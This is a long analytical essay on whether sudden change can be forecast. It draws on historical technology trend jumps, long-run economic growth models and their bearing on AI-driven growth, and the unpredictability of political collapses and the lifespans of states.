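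The *Great Eastern* belongs in the same group. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. Its owners never filled the holds, and they sold it after years of losses. It was eventually used to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

Jumps of this last kind are poor evidence about a technology that thousands of companies are trying to improve. Grace's figures partly support this. The 16 trends that concern a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

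Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) builds on this to argue that AI's general abilities will probably not jump. When billions of dollars go into a goal, the work splits into many streams. If the streams contribute separately, a leap in one of a hundred equal streams raises the average by only a hundredth as much. If they depend on each other, the slowest stream limits overall progress. The argument concerns jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in, so it doesn't rule out very fast change from year to year.

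The argument is reasonable, but AI Impacts' data do not test it. Grace lists whether jumps are rarer in trends that people are trying hard to improve as an unanswered question. The largest jump on the list came from the Manhattan Project, which was a huge and concentrated effort. The DeepMind paper also argues that thresholds will probably have little effect in AI, because thresholds are everywhere and jumps are still rare. But about half of the ten large jumps involved a threshold. A forecaster needs to know what share of thresholds lead to a jump, and nobody has counted the thresholds that did not.

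### How much depends on the curve

A jump is a departure from an expected path, and for several of these cases people can reasonably disagree about what that path was. Explosives doubled in power twice in about a thousand years before 1945. The Nagasaki bomb added a little over 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace, close to AI Impacts' figure. Assuming linear growth instead, the bomb came about three million years early, so the jump is enormous on either assumption.

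The *Great Eastern* is much more sensitive to the choice of trend, as its drop from about 400 years ahead to 11 or 13 showed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found the same problem in the British warships used for comparison. Their two measures of size contain eleven and six jumps on linear or exponential trends, but none on a hyperbolic trend.

The *Great Eastern* was unusual by the standards of the decades on either side of it, even though the hyperbola fits the warships better. The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, so no ship in 1858, however large, could have been much more than 13 years ahead of it. Although the curve described past ships well, its forecast was terrible. On many measures, about forty years passed before anybody built a larger ship.

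In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that the same ship was about 41 years ahead of its time in length. That figure is the time until a longer ship appeared, in 1899, so it relies on hindsight, whereas AI Impacts extended the earlier trend. Sempere also studied travel times round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was about one year ahead of its time if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. Counting by hours makes the orbit look ordinary, but extending that trend would soon predict negative travel times.

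Measuring jumps in years also makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. A measure that grows by 2 per cent a year has to rise about sevenfold at once to count as a large jump, while one that doubles every two years has to rise about a million billionfold. At that rate, even a fiftyfold leap, which users would notice, would count in the study as only a moderate jump of about ten years. This may partly explain why seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960.

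### Jumps and faster growth

In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a speed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and annual gains rose from 16 miles an hour to 129.

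Grace noticed at a glance that jumps seem linked to faster growth afterward, and wants somebody to check this properly. If the link is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming. But the method may produce part of the link. Suppose a measure has risen by 1 unit a year and then begins to rise smoothly by 50 units a year. If the next record comes three years later, it is 150 units higher, and the method records a jump of 147 years, even though only the growth rate changed and the data had a gap. The pyramids, which Grace describes as the start of a period of faster growth, may be partly an example of this.

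### A survey of fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by using a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He took 50 technologies from it, ranging from aviation to condoms, and read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

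With only 50 cases, that result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. Sempere's judgement is a bigger source of error than chance, and he suspects that his interest in jumps made him find too many. He guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

In the comments, someone who had worked on AI Impacts' study compared its list with Sempere's. Eight technologies appeared on both. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same share of Sempere's 12 held up, about five would remain, close to the guess of four, but eight cases are too few to settle much.

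Sempere found that technologies that did jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings if those came later. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance a year. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large robust jump at some point, with perhaps a 2 per cent chance each year if one happens at all. He says he based this increase on forecasting experience, not on a rule.

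Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24 per cent was quite reasonable as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. But the debate about AI concerns a jump around the time machines reach human ability. On Sempere's figures, the chance that a technology has a big jump in a particular five-year period is about 1.2 per cent (24 per cent of 5 per cent). Shah added that decades of hard work on AI should have used up the easy discoveries, and that nobody could name anything that should cause a jump. His own estimate was well below 5 per cent, before allowing for errors he hadn't thought of.

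The point about timing is strong unless human ability is a threshold, like the range an aeroplane needs to cross the Atlantic. If something in AI changes abruptly when systems can do all the work of their own designers, the average rate of jumps over a field's history will be a poor guide to what happens then.

Shah also reviewed the 12 big jumps and accepted only some. He agreed about nuclear weapons and printing, and tentatively about rockets and aluminium. He argued that petroleum use took off in the 1850s, but that use rises steeply whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and the question is whether heating a home or lighting a room suddenly became much cheaper. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, he noted, but governments had spent heavily on it, and people who expect continuity also expect more effort to bring faster progress.

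The most instructive disagreement is over the transistor. Sempere marked it as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all of today's chips, which engineers at Bell Labs first made in 1959. He credited the MOSFET with making integrated circuits possible, but the first integrated circuits used an older type of transistor. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than their rivals, and their great advantage, small size, took decades of further work to achieve. The economist William Nordhaus's figures on how much computing a dollar could buy show practically no change in the rate of progress around 1959.

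The MOSFET transformed the world without making the price of computing jump. It may also have kept progress going when older transistors would have reached their limits, but that would appear as a trend that didn't slow down, not as a jump. Excluding the transistor lowers Sempere's rate only from 24 to 22 per cent. The case matters more as a reason for caution about the other 11, because his method let him judge that a technology had jumped without first naming a measure.

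One commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless, because with enough archives and hindsight anybody can find a number that rose smoothly before a great change. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been trying to make sudden changes look gradual. He had counted radar as a jump partly because it abruptly made German submarines less effective, even though its inventors went through many versions.

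### What surrounds a major advance

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, looked at the same history for patterns in how major advances arrive. He did not check these patterns rigorously, and he took many of his examples from technologies that people had suggested as jumps.

The clearest pattern Korzekwa found is that the first version of a device is nearly always terrible. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop barely made it. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 with a simple design, while rivals worked on designs of more obvious practical value. Korzekwa thinks that an inventor who wants to show that something works at all will neglect everything else, because each extra requirement makes the job harder. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had very little enriched uranium or plutonium, and it was trying to win a war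 and keep its work secret, so its scientists solved the practical problems before they tested a bomb.

Progress often speeds up after an advance. Within ten years of the first 25-kiloton bombs, American engineers had made a 15-kiloton artillery shell and bombs a thousand times more powerful than the first ones. The main counterexample is computer chips, which improved very smoothly through several changes of method.

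Progress also tended to speed up before an advance. Lasers are far brighter than any earlier source of light, but 15 to 20 years before them, scientists on the Manhattan Project made extremely bright flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas. Korzekwa acknowledges a mundane explanation for this pattern. Most technologies were improving faster and faster between 1700 and 1950, so almost any advance in that period would follow unusually quick progress.

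He also found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody did it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection that saved people with deep infections. If AI follows these patterns, the first very capable system will be clumsy and will appear when progress is already fast, while experts are still arguing about whether it is possible.

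A critic answered that patterns like these are of very little use, because anyone can choose the technology, measure and period that give the pattern they want. The first nuclear weapons look ordinary in explosive power per dollar but extraordinary in explosive power per kilogram. If humanity survived a sudden takeoff, the critic expected some future blogger to draw a smooth curve through every version of the AI and conclude that nothing unusual had happened. He thought that people in the early twentieth century would have learned more about nuclear weapons from the measured weights of atoms than from the history of explosives.

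Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that the exceptions have visible causes. Uranium was so scarce and expensive that nobody would build a useless bomb to learn from it, whereas a useless laser cost little. This is a fair defence of the pattern about first versions, which others could test against new cases. The critic's complaint is stronger against the claim that progress was smooth on some measure, because that is true of nearly every change. Comparing atoms by weight works only when somebody already knows which physical fact matters.

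### Larger datasets

Researchers can partly answer the complaint by applying a single definition of progress to thousands of cases, as two groups did in 2026.

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The tasks include finding superconductors that work at higher temperatures, setting lap times in Formula 1 and winning programming contests. For each task, they put the attempts in order and marked every one that beat the previous best.

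If every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool, the second attempt would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of records would then be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows extremely slowly. If instead each attempt had the same fixed chance of improving on the best one, records would grow in proportion to attempts. Yin and Wang found that records grew at a rate between these two in all nine fields. They explain this with a model in which people sometimes start afresh and sometimes improve one part of the best existing solution. In this model, the number of records grows roughly as n / log n for a large number of attempts n. When attempts go from a thousand to a million, records grow about 500-fold in the model but only about double with independent draws.

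Records also came in clusters. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take, so a long standstill does not mean a breakthrough is overdue. This fits Grace's observation that one leap often begins a period of fast progress. Clustering also makes long-term progress on any one task hard to predict, because an early burst or stall has lasting effects.

These results do not give a new rate of jumps as AI Impacts defines them. Yin and Wang counted every record, however small, and measured the waits in attempts, not years. A long wait may last only an afternoon if thousands of people are competing. About 85 per cent of the attempts come from data-science contests on the website Kaggle, though the patterns also appear in the other eight fields.

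M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, came closer to measuring the size of steps. They used the catalogues of two electronic parts distributors, which together list about 1.74 million products. For each of 29 abilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached. They counted a year as an advance if that level improved by more than about 26 per cent over the previous year with data.

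Of the 63 episodes of advance the researchers found, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the total gain, compared with a third under steady progress. Selection explains part of this difference, because the researchers picked only periods whose first year was unusually good. Even so, the best electronic parts seem to improve in steps, with little progress in most years.

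A rise of 26 per cent in one year is small by AI Impacts' standard. It amounts to a jump of ten years only if the measure had been growing by about 2 per cent a year or less, and electronic parts often improve faster. Across a wider set of 204 abilities, advances occurred in about 11 per cent of the yearly observations, which makes them roughly a hundred times as common as AI Impacts' large jumps. Both findings can be true, because a technology can improve often in small steps and still hardly ever make a century's progress at once.

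M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast the steps, first with a simple model that used only the past record of each ability. Adding twenty facts about the market, including how many companies were competing and how the ordinary products were changing, made the forecasts worse. When the larger model's forecast was a 30 to 40 per cent chance of an advance, one followed 10 per cent of the time. Prices and sales figures, which the catalogues don't contain, might improve the forecasts.

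## Farming, industry and the long record of economic growth

Even inventions that far exceed their own trends seldom show up in figures for the whole economy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and that no single invention visibly sped it up. Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up enormously. Hanson used that record to make the best-known numerical forecast based on history, which is that the world economy might begin to double every few weeks.

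### Hanson's three modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody can measure prehistoric output, but most people lived near subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit these estimates well.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
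|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson then assumed the next speed-up would be about as large as the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the earlier speed-up factors, 246 and 144, gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At the slower of these rates, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year.

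He estimated when the next mode would begin by counting doublings. The foraging economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy seven or eight times. The industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so the next mode looked overdue. He also considered the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, in which the largest brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode will arrive around 2075.

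The weakest number in this calculation is the 6.3-year doubling time, because the world economy has never doubled that quickly. It comes from the formula Hanson used to join the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches from the old mode to the new one. The best-fitting value of a for the arrival of farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, which implies a transition so gradual that the formula puts the halfway point in 2020. Growth at that point should have been between 5 and 6 per cent a year, and output should have risen about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

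Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well. It gives a next doubling time between less than three weeks and four years. In the 2008 article he applied speed-ups of 60 and 250 times to the doubling time economists had observed, about 15 years. He concluded that output would double in "a week to a month", but those figures give three weeks to three months.

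The earlier transitions were gradual for the people who lived through them. Farming took a few thousand years to take over and industry a few centuries. Hanson calls them sudden because each took less time than the old economy needed to double. But a few thousand years is only 1 or 2 per cent of foraging's doubling time, while a few centuries is about a third of farming's. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, those proportions give a transition of about three months to five years. The precedents support a quick transition only if transitions get shorter as doubling times do, and there are only two precedents to judge from.

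### A single accelerating curve

The same record can also be read as one continuous acceleration. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. World population is a little over 8 billion, and its growth rate has fallen by about half since peaking at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968.

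In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BC. He found that the growth rate has risen roughly with the square root of output, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. His model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, which can delay growth or bring it forward. When he ran it forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), a technical version of the work, gives the same date.

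There is an economic reason to expect growth to accelerate. Doubling the number of workers, machines and skills roughly doubles output. If technology, meaning how much people get out of the same inputs, also doubles, output quadruples. People can then invest four times as much, so the next round of growth is larger still. Technology differs from machines because everyone can use the same idea at once, while only one person at a time can use a drill.

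Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the system is unstable and that the model stops working at some point before then, not as a forecast. When he included natural resources that production uses up, projected output collapsed instead of exploding.

He also tested whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around the curve by fitting the model to data up to 1700 and simulating the years that followed. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Similar tests put output in 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, while output in every year he tested since 1990 was unusually low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break from the curve, and recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts.

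### How much warning there would be

Both readings lead to extraordinarily fast growth, but they differ in how it would begin. Suppose the economy is growing by 3 per cent a year. On a single curve where each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the last, growth rises steadily. In a simple version of Hanson's account, a new sector that doubles every month appears inside an old economy that keeps growing at 3 per cent. The table shows growth over the preceding twelve months at points leading up to the first time output doubles within a year.

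| Time before output first doubles in a year | Single curve | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 9% | 3% |
| 10 years | 16% | 3% |
| 5 years | 28% | 3% |
| 1 year | 67% | 3% |
| 6 months | 80% | 4.5% |
| At that moment | 100% | 100% |

If growth followed the curve, people would have decades of rising growth to notice, and the economy would pass Christiano's test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, whereas under the new mode it would fail. A year beforehand, the new sector would make up only about 0.02 per cent of output, too little to show in the totals, so economists would have to look for it directly. Hanson expects a smoother change, and calculates that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

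Hanson's account, like Yudkowsky's, is compatible with ordinary growth right up to the transition, whereas under Roodman's curve growth should already have risen. A smooth version of the curve that ends in 2047 implies growth of more than 8 per cent a year by now, but the actual rate is about 3 per cent.

### How poor the early figures are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the data behind the accelerating curve and found very little support for it. Much of the argument goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series uses the same estimates for the early millennia of farming. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July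 2026, goes back only to the year 1.

Small errors in population estimates matter because the argument compares growth rates across long periods. Suppose world population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before. But if there were more people in the year 1 than historians think, and population only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about 60-fold growth. That is close to the usual estimates for the earlier period, so the evidence of acceleration disappears.

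Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that there is less reason to expect another explosion than people had supposed. Commenting on the review, Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but thought this should make people more uncertain rather than more confident in separate growth modes. He argued that a model with three exponentials needs more parameters than a single curve and fits the better data since 1500 badly. He added that the usual case for separate revolutions rests on historians' traditional account, which is also partly guesswork.

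Brad DeLong, the economic historian whose output series Hanson used, still sees some acceleration during the farming era. In *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026), he estimates technology growth at less than 3 per cent a century before the year 200, 8 per cent a century from 800 to 1600, and 2 per cent a year today. These estimates support the view that change was gradual within the era, though they depend on the kind of early evidence Garfinkel distrusts.

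Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that data on the foraging and early farming eras are poor, but better data would not give him more growth modes. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as the two earlier ones, it would have only a one in three chance of falling within their range. Counting the step from brain growth to foraging as a third speed-up raises the chance to one in two. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is narrow mainly because the sample is tiny.

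### Steady growth and how long it can last

The best argument that the present rate of economic growth is stable is that output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). That period included electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers, so a technology can transform daily life without making growth permanently faster.

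Tom Davidson uses a change in family size to explain why economic growth once accelerated but has recently been steady. In the past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1900, people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop. On this account, growth would stay steady only as long as the number of people who can have ideas does not depend on output. AI systems that do research could restore that link, because a richer economy can build more of them.

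Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that economic growth cannot continue at a steady rate forever. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. There are probably fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more matter. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replied by imagining that every atom in the galaxy became a person living for a year, with each second worth as much as a year of today's world output. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach even that total in a little over 9,000 years. He counts about ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this shortens the time by only a century or so. He accepts that still greater value is possible in principle, but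 sees no reason to expect it on the basis of a trend a couple of hundred years old.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that economies naturally grow by a few per cent a year. It is much weaker as a forecast for this century, because a limit 8,200 years away is compatible with another 500 years of ordinary growth. It also gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than a slowdown. Karnofsky names stagnation and collapse as the other possibilities, and he takes an explosion seriously because growth has accelerated in the past. In *A note on historical economic growth* he says that his case would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate growth modes, but that Hanson's version of that history also points to dramatic change within about a century.

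### What economists expect from AI

Most economists do not expect explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of about 1.7 per cent.

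The survey also asked economists to suppose that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, they predicted growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Their caution is therefore mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than whether it will exist. One reason they gave was that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

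Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians do. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found that estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The highest come from models of automated labour, which do not need prehistoric data.

These models start from the fact that machines need workers. In a standard model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. If AI could do all the work, people could build more AI workers and machines, and doubling both would double output. Some of that output would be used for the next doubling. If technology also improved, each doubling would be faster than the last.

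The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this depends on a "knife edge". If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to the number of machines, returns diminish and growth eventually settles down. That is correct in the long run, but growth could be very fast for a long time first. If output rises as the 0.9 power of the stock of machines, for example, output per machine halves only once there are about a thousand times as many machines.

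Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the forecast. Suppose people must still do a tenth of all tasks, and nothing can substitute for them. If everyone moved to those tasks, output could rise about tenfold, and after that only as fast as people improved at the work. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 26 per cent a year if it took ten years, but less than 5 per cent if it took fifty. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the field and reports that the effect on growth depends on such bottlenecks, on how well machines can replace people, and on how new ideas are produced.

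History cannot settle any of those three questions, because no past economy had machines that could replace nearly all human labour. But the industrial revolution is fairly well documented, and it is good evidence that the growth rate can change enormously. History also gives some support to the idea that growth speeds up when output can produce more people with ideas, though the early data are too poor to show how closely growth followed this pattern. Economists who point out that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth also rely on history, from a much shorter period with better data, and the same reasoning in 1700 would have ruled out growth of 2 per cent a year.

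## Political collapses and how far they can be foreseen

A government can fall in weeks, whereas growth rates take decades or longer to change. On 7 October 1989 the rulers of East Germany celebrated the state's fortieth anniversary, and a month later crowds were crossing the Berlin Wall. Poland already had a non-communist prime minister, and by the end of the year the communist parties of Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had lost their monopoly on power or were giving it up. The historian Mark Kramer writes in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that in the mid-1980s no one expected these regimes to collapse peacefully before the end of the decade. The collapses are a very good example for people who warn of sudden breaks, but how strongly they support that warning depends partly on whether observers missed visible signs.

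### Hidden opposition

*Now Out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. People who dislike a government often hide their opinion, because open opposition is dangerous when few others join in. People can see only what others say in public, so even the government's opponents overestimate its support. The government can therefore look secure even when a small shock would bring it down.

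Kuran had set out a full model two years earlier, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person weighs the rewards and punishments of taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. In a simplified version, x is a person's private position, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and S is the share of people who openly back the opposition. Backing the opposition is worth S + x to that person, and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The model includes S because a larger side can offer its members more company and protection, and x because people prefer to say what they think. The person backs the opposition when S exceeds 1 − x. Someone whose x is 0.9 joins the opposition once more than a tenth of the population has. Someone whose x is 0.3 mostly prefers the government and joins the opposition only once more than seven-tenths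 have.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this kind of switching point a person's threshold. His example was a riot, where each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes out alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would follow the first person, and the protest would end with one participant.

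The two groups have average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, so a pollster who privately interviewed all ten people in each group would find hardly any difference between the group about to revolt and the group that will stay at home.

Real crowds may be less sensitive to such details. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less dependent on them and therefore easier to predict. Suppose that each of the nine people at home has a 5 per cent chance each day of going out on impulse and staying out. One extra person is enough to bring out all the rest, and the chance that at least one goes out is 37 per cent on the first day and 99 per cent within ten days. An observer who knew the thresholds could be almost certain that the protest would grow, but could not predict the day.

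### Surprise and hindsight

Kuran collected evidence that political collapses surprised even the people with most at stake. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin said that his generation would die before the revolution came, and the Tsar fell less than two months later.

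Most ordinary East Germans did not foresee the revolution of 1989 either. At Kuran's request, a German polling institute asked East Germans early in 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said that it had surprised them completely. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, so the true figure was probably higher.

Once a regime has fallen, people talk freely about grievances they used to hide, and historians have plenty of material to explain why it had to fall. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. The causes listed in history books are therefore a poor guide to what anybody could have known at the time.

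Kuran chose these revolutions because they were surprises. He compares his approach to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. This is a sensible way to learn how surprises happen, but it doesn't show how many governments that look secure really are. On 4 June 1989, Polish voters overwhelmingly rejected their communist government, while the Chinese army shot protesters in Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party is still in power. Without knowing people's thresholds and whether soldiers would fire, nobody could have used the model to predict which government would last.

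Some of the missing information existed. The Czechoslovak government polled its own citizens, but the bulletin reporting the results warned pollsters not to show them even to friends. Other signs were public. Soviet tanks had put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and by 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it fairly clear that he would not send them again. In Kuran's model, this change lowers nearly everyone's threshold at once.

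Each collapse also made the next one easier to foresee. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who witnessed much of it, remarked that the change took ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. By November 1989, observers did not need a theory of hidden preferences to think the government in Prague was in danger.

Historians also disagree about how much the crowds mattered. In *Uncivil Society*, which received a critical review in the New York Review of Books, Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishment brought down its own system. He calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A bank run is a threshold process too, since each depositor rushes to withdraw once enough others have. On Kotkin's reading, however, the warning was in the state's debts, which somebody could have added up, although the East German government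 kept those figures secret as well.

### Gott's estimate at the Berlin Wall

Even if nobody can see what people privately think, a regime's age may be some guide to how long it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's life, which gave a 50 per cent chance that it came in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. There was therefore an even chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, as Futility Closet's *The Copernicus Method* (2012) recounts. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

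Gott (1993) later published the rule in the journal *Nature*, with a more cautious version in which something's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past, with 95 per cent confidence. For the Wall in 1969, that meant between about eleven weeks and 312 more years. Gott also applied it to humanity, and got a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

The rule's success with the Berlin Wall is weak evidence for it, because a prediction with an even chance of being right succeeds half the time, and the story would be less famous if this one had failed. The rule was also no help in predicting the date. It implies that something of age A has a chance of A / (A + t) of lasting at least t more years. By that formula, the Wall had about a 29 per cent chance in 1969 of lasting another 20 years, and in the autumn of 1989, at the age of 28, it had only about a 3 per cent chance of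 falling within a year.

A better test used the 313 world leaders in power on the day Gott's article appeared. With one case still undecided, Gott reported that 94.55 per cent of their remaining times in office fell within the 95 per cent range. This is very close to the predicted share, but the range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. For a leader who has been in power for four years, it runs from about five weeks to 156 years.

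Critics raise a deeper objection that the rule can be right about a population as a whole but wrong about almost everyone in it. In a large population with people of every age, about half have more years ahead of them than behind, as Gott's rule predicts. But the same rule gives a one-year-old an even chance of dying before the age of two, and a ninety-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. These errors cancel out across the population. Gott's check on world leaders tested the average, but someone making a prediction about a particular wall or government also knows its age and usually much else about it.

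A long past is still some evidence that a thing will last. Suppose two kinds of wall look the same, but one has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year and the other has a 20 per cent chance. If a new wall is equally likely to be either, its chance of falling in its first year is 10.5 per cent. Most of the fragile walls fall within eight years, so a wall still standing then has only about a 4 per cent chance of falling in the next year. It is probably one of the sturdier kind, though it has not become any stronger. A long past is therefore reassuring if we know nothing else, but not once we know how quickly things of that kind usually end.

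### How long states have lasted

Researchers have tried to measure whether the hazard rate of states and empires falls with age, as Gott's rule implies, stays constant, or rises. The hazard rate is the chance that a state or empire that has lasted until now ends in the next period.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age, but his data covered only about forty empires, from 3000 BC to AD 600. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, reached the same conclusion with 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. If the chance of collapse is constant, half of them should have ended within about 207 years, and half had ended by 210. The close fit is slightly less impressive than it looks, because he calculated the average from the same data he used for the test.

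Using methods from medical research on the risk of death, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. In humans the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, so hardly anybody lives much past 100, but some states that survived their second century lasted far longer (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

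The three views give very different forecasts for the next fifty years:

| Age of the state | Gott's rule | Constant rate, average life 298 years | Scheffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% chance of ending | 15% | Lowest risk |
| 50 years | 50% | 15% | Higher |
| 200 years | 20% | 15% | Highest |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 15% | About as high as at 200 |

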